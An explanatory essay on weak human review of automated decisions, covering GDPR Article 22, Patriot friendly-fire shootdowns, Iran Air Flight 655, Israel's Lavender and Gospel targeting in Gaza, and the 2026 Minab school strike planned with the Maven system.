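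Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency could hire someone to approve every finding without reading it, but European data protection authorities say that this does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency therefore cannot be sure of avoiding Article 22 by adding an official who relies heavily on the computer's answer.

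Even a conscientious official would have reached many of the same wrong findings in Michigan if the rules still treated a claimant's silence as fraud. The US Department of Labor's requirement was more useful here because it called for a complete investigation, with a chance to rebut the accusation, before any finding of fraud.

Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, giving organisations more freedom to automate significant decisions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. Safeguards that depend on a request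 are weakest for someone like Cahoo, who did not open the agency's messages and so would not have known to make one.

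## Air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and Iran Air Flight 655

An air defence crew may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire at an approaching object, and it cannot undo shooting down a friendly aircraft. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, could spend a year on a case and return the money if it was wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen after their computers reported enemy missiles that did not exist. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board. The crew was mistaken about the airliner's altitude, which the ship's computer had reported correctly.

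### Why machines took over air defence

A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 30 seconds. If radar first detects it at that distance, the crew has less than 30 seconds to decide, because its own missile, the interceptor, needs time to get there. Suppose the crew has to hit the incoming missile at least 10 kilometres away, and the interceptor takes 10 seconds to fly that far. Then

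*time to decide = (30,000 m − 10,000 m) ÷ 1,000 m/s − 10 s = 10 seconds.*

An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second would leave the crew 70 seconds. If four missiles arrive together, a crew that approves every shot separately has two and a half seconds for each. Warships also carry close-in guns as a last defence. A missile two kilometres away, travelling at one kilometre a second, will hit the ship in two seconds, so people can only switch the gun on beforehand and let it fire by itself. People usually have more time when software helps them choose targets on the ground, because buildings don't move.

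The US Army therefore let a computer do most of the fighting in Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that it deployed briefly in the 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the computer took over once people had given permission to start. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, thinks this was reasonable because Safeguard would have fired at the edge of space in the first minutes of a nuclear war, when the Army would have accepted a high risk of error.

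### The Patriot's two modes

The Patriot, which entered service in 1984, works much lower in the sky, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly. Its radar detects an object and its computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators see these classifications as icons on a screen. The system also sends the object a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Soldiers call this "identification friend or foe", or IFF.

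A Patriot operator must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode (in the loop) and can veto shots in automatic mode (on the loop). Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it gave the crew few points at which to influence the computer's choices.

Engineers had adapted this mode from Safeguard. Hawley's early studies supported the view that its rules were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told crews not to use it. But in the 1991 Gulf War they had to use it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which came too fast for the semi-automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the crews did not shoot any down, and the Army came away trusting the system. It then cut training and staffed the batteries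 with less experienced crews. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, to no effect.

### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery on its screen. The crew had about a minute to decide. It sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The crew had followed the rules for self-defence, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

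The crew did check, but the check was not independent of the computer's answer. The computer already treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so asking again only confirmed the silence. The Tornado had two ways of identifying itself, and both failed:

- **The encrypted code:** the Tornado's transmitter had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show.
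- **The unencrypted code:** all coalition aircraft used one, but nobody had loaded the codes into this battery's equipment.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. With better links, the crew might have received the missing codes and would have had a wider view of the aircraft nearby.

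The British board of inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Safer remedies did not depend on anyone's judgement during that minute. The board said the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which covered types from all over the world, should have been much narrower, to match what Iraq was known to have. Mission planners could have taken the Patriots into account when routing returning aircraft. The Tornado may not have responded to any IFF query during its flight, so a test after take-off could have revealed the fault hours earlier. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended such a test for every aircraft.

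### An order to get ready

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could not launch a missile until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18 fighters were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq when a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile. Hawley writes that the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but either did not know or forgot that they were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched to its own seeker as it neared its target. The seeker found no missile but detected one of the fighters, whose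 pilot was killed.

According to US Central Command's summary, in a press report kept by the AI Incident Database, the battery instead mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and headquarters repeated the error. In either case, the commanders' extra safeguard gave a person a chance to prevent the shot, but his order had an unintended consequence. If the launcher had required a separate command to fire, he would have had the second look he wanted.

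An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair because the board knew afterwards which evidence mattered, whereas the officer had to find it during the missile's flight, and because his crews had acted as the Army had trained them to.

In a third incident, according to the U.S. Army, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery but hurt nobody. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one, so people in the air were making identification errors too.

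### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board conceded that the missiles were easier to hit because they were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

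But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days. The two mistaken shootdowns were only about one per 20,500 missions, but they made up 18 per cent of the Patriots' 11 engagements. As with police cameras in a crowd, that percentage depends on how many real targets there are. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, with the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. The board considered the largely automatic procedure suitable for such a heavy attack, but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

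The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support this. It also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly. Training exercises had revealed this many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Data did not flow reliably between Patriots, radar aircraft and warships either, so a battery could be "very much alone". More control would be of limited use to operators without better information, as it had been to the Patriot crew that had a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado.

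According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a critic of the Patriot, proposed a simpler rule of never firing at aircraft, because Iraq's air force was not flying. The rule was sensible but would not have been enough by itself, because both crews believed they were firing at missiles.

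### Why people are poor monitors of reliable machines

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He seems hardly to have been exaggerating. In Iraq, the coalition's roughly 60 Patriot units fired at 11 targets in a month, or fewer than one target for every five units.

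Hawley argued that reliable automation makes the people supervising it worse at their job. Watching a screen for hours when nothing happens is mentally tiring, and attention drops. Each day without an error also gives the crew another reason to trust the machine and skip a check. Operators who no longer control the engagements themselves become less aware of what is going on around them, and over months they lose the underlying skill. In terms of the timing condition, they need more time to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do, while the missile's speed stays the same.

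He therefore argues that, contrary to common belief, a more automatic system needs operators who are at least as expert, because they have to understand how the computer reaches its answers to know when to doubt them. With a badly trained crew, the weapon may in practice be fully automatic. The Army had emphasised drills that certified people quickly. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that a 2003 Army briefing admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed for tracking aircraft "have atrophied".

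Simulators help, but it is hard to simulate the extreme situations in which a person most needs to intervene. Hawley recommends training crews on difficult cases so that they learn by experience when to trust the system.

Hawley's report is a personal account by someone who had argued with the Army for years, and it contains no experiment that separates the effects of boredom from those of bad training or missing radio links. But he had made the argument in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the shootdowns, and one of the investigators told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley says only that specialists can predict the kinds of mistake people will make with such systems, but not how many or when.

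### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 9:47 a.m. an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The Vincennes carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced air defence system, which recorded the flight second by second. Investigators could therefore compare the recordings with what the crew remembered. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, gives the sequence:

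| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:48 | 44 | 2,500 | The crew is treating the aircraft as unidentified and possibly hostile |
| 9:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 9:51 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge |
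| 9:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain had planned to fire at this distance but waits |
| 9:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Operators report that the aircraft is descending |
| 9:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship launches two missiles |

The airliner did not descend before the missiles hit it, and it sent only a civilian code. The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, but his IFF equipment kept picking up signals from the area around the airport until he moved it by hand, which he did not do for almost 90 seconds. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and American intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, so the report of an F-14 seemed plausible. Someone checked the list of scheduled flights but did not find this one. The flight was 27 minutes late, the room was dark and the airport was in another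 time zone (Cox, 2018, *The Fog of War*).

One operator reported, louder and louder, that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously bends new information to fit what they already believe. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the reports on without looking at his own screen, and the large displays the captain used did not show altitude. The captain was also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and a sharp turn to bring another gun to bear had thrown books and equipment across the control room.

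Cox, the director of the Navy's history office, gives an additional explanation. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number. The airliner was first 4474, but the computer changed its number to 4131, which another ship, USS Sides, was using for it. The computer reassigned 4474 to an American jet far away. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew correctly told him that it was descending at 450 knots, but they were describing the jet. Fogarty did not adopt this explanation, though his timeline gives it some support. At 9:52 an operator on the Vincennes briefly called up track 4474, which was then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. If Cox is right, the captain received accurate data about the wrong aircraft because the computer had reassigned the track number, and the crew were not solely to blame.

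Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied solely on the information from Aegis. But a fully automatic Aegis would not necessarily have spared the airliner. The system measured altitude well but could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. If its rule had been to fire at any unidentified aircraft that flew towards the ship and ignored warnings, it would also have fired on the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude was decisive, since a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. But General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last false report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

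The captain of the Vincennes learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He had more than three times as long as the Tornado crew, but still not enough time to check what his staff told him. The commander of USS Sides had a less advanced radar but judged the aircraft to be an airliner, partly because it was climbing steadily and emitting no radar signals typical of an F-14. He assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture, so he did not share his assessment with the ship.

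The Navy punished nobody, and Fogarty found that the captain had acted prudently on the information he had. Other officers thought the captain's aggressive handling of the ship had created the emergency. Cox notes that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters against standing orders while pursuing the gunboats, and that the Navy at first withheld this. Crowe initially told reporters that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor. The investigation contradicted him on both points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe later recommended redesigning the Aegis displays so that a captain could see the most important information, including whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, without looking back and forth between screens.

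### The price of putting people back in control

Despite this, Hawley does not oppose automatic air defence. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew that insists on approving each shot may let some through. He considers such distrust a mistake, as was the trust that led to the shootdowns in Iraq. A computer can also help people fire less. In 2003 the coalition did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

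There is good evidence that automatic interception worked against the nine missiles of 2003, but the evidence for 1991 is much weaker. Patriot units in the Gulf War did not routinely record their radar data, so the dispute over how many Scuds they stopped has been hard to settle.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. Hawley says the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop, so the rule was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

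The Army also added checks before firing and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. It did not make the courses much longer, and it continued to move people to other jobs before they were fully proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when the test departed from its script.

Air defences have shot down other airliners since 1988, including Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in July 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence weapons, examines both alongside Flight 655 and the Patriot cases.

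## Approval of machine-selected targets in Gaza

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers used software to help choose people and buildings to bomb. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, because the army had asked him to check only one thing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute because it believed a missile was coming straight at it, whereas the officer was approving attacks on men in their own homes. The military rejects the officer's account and says that an analyst independently examines every target.

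The officer's account appears in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the software. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage doesn't add a second group of witnesses. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) still gave reporters' interviews with Israeli analysts as the main source of public information about Lavender.

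### Lavender and the Gospel

The officers described Lavender as a program that gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Lavender learns the characteristics of known members from surveillance data and looks for other people who share them. A 2021 book by an officer who later commanded the intelligence unit 8200 describes a machine of this kind without naming Lavender. Its examples of suspicious signs include changing phones every few months, moving house often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. These signs are weak in wartime. One of Abraham's sources pointed out that people in Gaza constantly lose their phones or give them to relatives during war.

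The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures where the army believes militants operate. Both programs are decision-support systems, which propose or rank options and leave the formal decision to a person.

The 2021 book described a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and the Gospel greatly reduced the bottleneck in finding them. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military had at times found only 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas in 2021 the machine produced 100 a day. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation from November 2023, includes his remarks. It also quotes a member of the military's target division who said that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

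Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, compared with 100 to 125 a day in the 2014 war. By mid-December the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

### From a score to a strike

The officers said that in earlier wars, the only people the army bombed in their homes were senior commanders. An intelligence officer first had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior commander, then find out where he lived and when he was home. This was slow, but the list contained only a few dozen names.

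On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. The army then decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target of this kind, whatever his rank. The list grew to tens of thousands, far too many for the old procedure. In the officers' account, a junior member's score led to a strike as follows:

1. **Selection:** officers set a threshold, and Lavender marked people who scored above it. On days when they ran short of targets, they lowered the threshold.
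2. **Approval:** an officer checked that the target was male, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.
3. **Tracking:** officers entered the man in programs that followed his movements. One of these, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when he entered his family's house.
4. **Choice of bomb:** the army used unguided bombs on junior members to save expensive ones. Such a bomb could bring down the whole house.
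5. **Civilian deaths:** the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior member, and software estimated, often wrongly, how many people were at home.
6. **Strike:** aircraft bombed the house, usually at night. On several occasions the man was not there, because nobody had checked again in real time.

Lavender at first only assisted the officers. About two weeks into the war, they checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the list. From that point, the sources said, officers had to treat Lavender's choice much like an order and were not required to look at the intelligence behind it.

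Some of the claims have more support than others. Four of the six officers said the list had about 37,000 people. The 20-second figure comes from a senior officer, whom the article calls B., describing his own routine. Several sources described the check that the target was male. B. also explained that the number of people on the list depended on the threshold and that 37,000 was its peak.

### An error rate of 10 per cent

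The army's own sample suggests the number of mistakes on the full list:

*37,000 people × 10 per cent = 3,700 people wrongly marked.*

This figure is rough, partly because the sample was small. If "several hundred" means 400, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or 2,600 to 4,800 people, from sampling error alone.

Lowering the threshold matters more, because people with lower scores are more likely to be wrongly marked. Suppose that 20,000 people score above 90, and 5 per cent of them are wrongly marked. A sample of this group would suggest that Lavender is 95 per cent accurate. Suppose officers then lower the threshold to 80 to get more targets, which adds 17,000 people, of whom 20 per cent are wrongly marked. A test at one threshold is therefore weak evidence of the list's accuracy at another, and B. said the threshold kept changing.

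The result also depends on who counts as a member. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not regard as militants. Training on their communications would lead the program to mark other people with similar civilian jobs. A reviewer using the same loose definition of a member would then count those identifications as correct.

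About 2.3 million people lived in Gaza, so 3,700 mistakes would mean that Lavender wrongly marked about one in 600 people who were not militants. As with police cameras, the share of the list that is wrong is more useful than this rate to an officer deciding whether to act.

The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so the error rate does not mean that it killed 3,700 people by mistake. Identification errors also do not account for most of the civilian deaths in such strikes. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 houses like this, and ten of the marked men were not militants, the strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. A perfect check of identity would prevent ten strikes and save 110 people, while a limit of five civilian deaths per strike would prevent all 100 strikes. B. said that when the army temporarily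 lowered the limit to five, attacks became very difficult because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home.

The Palestinian health ministry counted some 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, but the figure does not show how many died in strikes on people marked by Lavender. Some of the heaviest bombing came before the army had approved Lavender's list for general use. According to the military, half of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were "power targets", a category that included high-rise blocks and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 that the army hit these to put pressure on Hamas through the civilian population.

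### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) described Lavender differently in a statement to the Guardian, calling it "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether somebody is one.

The IDF (2024) set out its procedure in more detail on a web page last updated in October 2026. An analyst examines the sources behind a suggestion from the Gospel and decides whether the object is a lawful target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that decision. Other specialists then give their assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Under this procedure, a person's presence in the Lavender database cannot be the sole basis for attacking him.

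| Question | Officers interviewed by +972 | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender produce? | A score for each person and a list of targets | Organised intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack |
| Who checks a junior target? | An officer, who confirms only that he is male | An analyst, who examines the evidence independently |
| How many civilian deaths are acceptable? | A fixed number for all junior targets | A separate judgement for each strike |
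| Which bombs does the army use? | Unguided ones for junior targets | Mostly precision-guided ones across all strikes |

The two answers about bombs can both be true because they describe different groups of strikes, but the other answers conflict. Both sides agree that analysts used the two programs in Gaza and that a person formally approved each target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis of the two accounts, adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. In November 2023, an IDF spokesperson had praised the Gospel for producing targets "at a fast pace".

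The denial that any program predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Colonel Yoav", who headed Unit 8200's centre for data science and AI. According to +972, which obtained the recording and slides, he described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and chose a threshold, and he stressed that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing a different program, but his lecture is the best evidence for this part of the officers' account because it doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

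The dispute over the approval step is harder to settle. On its page, the IDF explains what its rules require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. They said the army itself had approved the shortcut, which would mean they were not simply breaking the rules. Records of how long analysts spent on each file and how many suggestions they rejected would show who is right, but the IDF page contains no such figures.

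Later publications have added more criticism than new evidence about those 20 seconds. In June 2025 a United Nations special rapporteur wrote that the Israeli military had developed Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" to generate lists of targets. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) quotes her report and credits Human Rights Watch with finding that four of the military's digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that officers had little opportunity to contest Lavender's choices because they could defer to it. It takes the 10 per cent error rate from earlier sources, so it adds no new evidence for that figure.

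### What the approval step could catch

If the officers' account is right, the approval step could catch only one kind of mistake, a woman on the list. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check would miss all of these. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". More time would not have helped, because officers had no duty to check anything except the target's sex.

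Lavender formally had a human in the loop. B. said officers dropped their early checks once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time, which suggests some automation bias. But they were also following army policy, which was not to investigate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of automation bias, likewise attributes the use of Lavender to the level of confidence that human commanders accepted. Training officers to be more sceptical would have changed little under that policy.

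The number of people to review does not explain the 20-second checks either. B. said he checked dozens of people a day, but 60 checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 people would have taken about 6,200 hours. A hundred analysts working eight hours a day could have finished in eight days, and the target division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. Ten minutes may be too short to establish that somebody belongs to an armed group, but it would have allowed an analyst to ask whose phone it was. The same pressure for output exists elsewhere. The Conversation cites a Bloomberg report that an American operator can approve up to 80 targets an hour with software, compared with 30 without it.

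Officers had to act quickly once the tracking program found a man at home, because he might stay for only a few hours. But they could have checked his identity days earlier, before entering him in the program. They had to wait until the last minute to check whether he was still in the house, and on several occasions nobody checked.

One officer defended the policy by saying that there is no time in war to investigate every target and that a junior militant does not justify the effort. Waiting is risky, because a militant may attack Israeli soldiers in the meantime. But another source called the junior members "garbage targets" because they mattered so little to the fighting, which makes it harder to justify bombing their homes before checking who they were. B. gave a different defence, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. He may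 be right that grieving soldiers make worse choices, but people still chose the threshold and the number of civilians they were willing to kill, and several officers described a desire for revenge in the army at the time.

The officers disagreed about how long the mass bombing of junior members' homes lasted. One, whom the article calls E., said it took place only in the first week or two. This is hard to reconcile with the other sources, who said the army approved the list about two weeks into the war and extended the tracking to everyone on it a few weeks later. They agreed that by April 2024 the army no longer produced junior targets in large numbers for attacks on homes. The reasons they mentioned were American pressure, the need to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and that most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed. None said the army had stopped because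 reviewers found too many mistakes.

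## The Iran war of 2026 and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry say that the missiles were American. Analysts, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target and approved it with confidence because their records still described the school as part of a naval base. This differs from the Israeli officers' account of Gaza, in which reviewers had no duty to look at the evidence against a target.

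### What Maven does

American planners prepared the attack with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir made for choosing targets and planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by the time of the war, Maven combined information on enemy positions from radar, satellites, drones and intercepted communications in a single display, replacing eight or nine separate systems. An officer could click on a target, and the program would propose a unit to attack it, a route and a weapon.

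In late 2024 Palantir added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to its program. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work. With Claude, commanders could ask the program for a list of radar stations or missile batteries, for example, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the program could read the damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes.

Accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says it scanned and summarised documents. Military Times says it ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped to identify places of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the strongest claim, that Claude suggested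 roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This claim is the least certain of the four, because American planners had been listing fixed targets in Iran for decades before Claude existed.

The language models reportedly made Maven much faster. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist, says that more than 179 data feeds flow into the system and that the number of targets it can process a day rose from about 1,000 to 5,000, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. This is far below even Maven's older processing capacity. Only the first day, with more than 1,000 targets struck, is known to have reached that level.

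Planners may study several targets for each one they attack, so the extra capacity could still have been useful, but not for long, because the military was running out of places worth attacking. O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

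People gave the final approval. Under American doctrine a commander decides whether to strike, and Cooper said humans kept the authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express. So Maven was a decision-support system with a human in the loop. But that human check can be weak. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who at first distrusted the software but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had picked each target. One soldier's habit doesn't show how reviewers worked in the Iran campaign, but automation bias there would look like this.

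### The figure of 86 seconds

Critics of the campaign often say that officers had about 86 seconds for each target. War on the Rocks, an online journal on defence, derives the figure from the first day's strikes:

*86,400 seconds in a day ÷ 1,000 targets = 86.4 seconds per target.*

This is the average interval between strikes. It would also be the time available for each decision if one reviewer had handled every target in sequence during those 24 hours, but several teams worked in parallel and had started before the war. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. By the earliest reported time, the missiles hit Minab about an hour after the bombing began, so somebody must have approved that target beforehand. Albergotti's sources say that people would have looked over fixed targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and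 that many of the files were much older.

The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the targets or for how long, but invented numbers show how much the answer depends on them. Suppose that 50 teams each worked 12 hours a day for three days:

*50 teams × 36 hours ÷ 1,000 targets = 1.8 hours per target.*

That is 75 times as long as 86 seconds. But if one commander also had to sign for every target in the same three days, he or she would have had 36 hours for 1,000 signatures, or about two minutes and ten seconds each. The popular 86-second figure is therefore a poor guide to how long the military spent on a target, but perhaps a fair one to how long the last person in the chain could spend on it. It is also a calculation, whereas the 20-second figure from Gaza came from an officer describing his own routine.

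Two minutes may be enough to approve a good file, but it is not enough to discover that a file is wrong, so the commander who gives final approval depends on someone having caught any errors earlier.

### A school in the target database

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show that a wall separating the school from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

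At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not connected to the database from which the military develops its targets. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late. The Decoder, citing an earlier article on the inquiry, adds that staff reviewed the building several times and never corrected the entry.

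The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that people there knew the lists were out of date. The centre was updating them until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff.

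Press reports often blame old satellite pictures. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. But a picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground, which were there by 2018. Either the staff used older images than reported, or they mistook the school in the picture for a naval building. People can easily make that mistake when they already believe a label, and in that case newer pictures alone would not have corrected it.

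For more than six years after the analyst wrote the note, anyone who connected it to the target entry could have saved the school.

### Days to check a thousand targets

The last chances to correct the Minab site's classification came in late February 2026. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, and the naval arm of the Revolutionary Guard was high on Centcom's list. When negotiations with Iran collapsed, staff had to finish in days work that would normally have taken much longer. They entered the site into Maven along with the other candidates, still under its old classification, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

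CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* say that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets and prompted users to verify old intelligence again.

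Another check was missing because Hegseth had removed most of the people who did it. The Pentagon had built up teams to reduce civilian harm after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The cuts left fewer than 20 people across several of these teams, about a tenth of the earlier number, and reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. Such reviews had become routine, although they were never compulsory.

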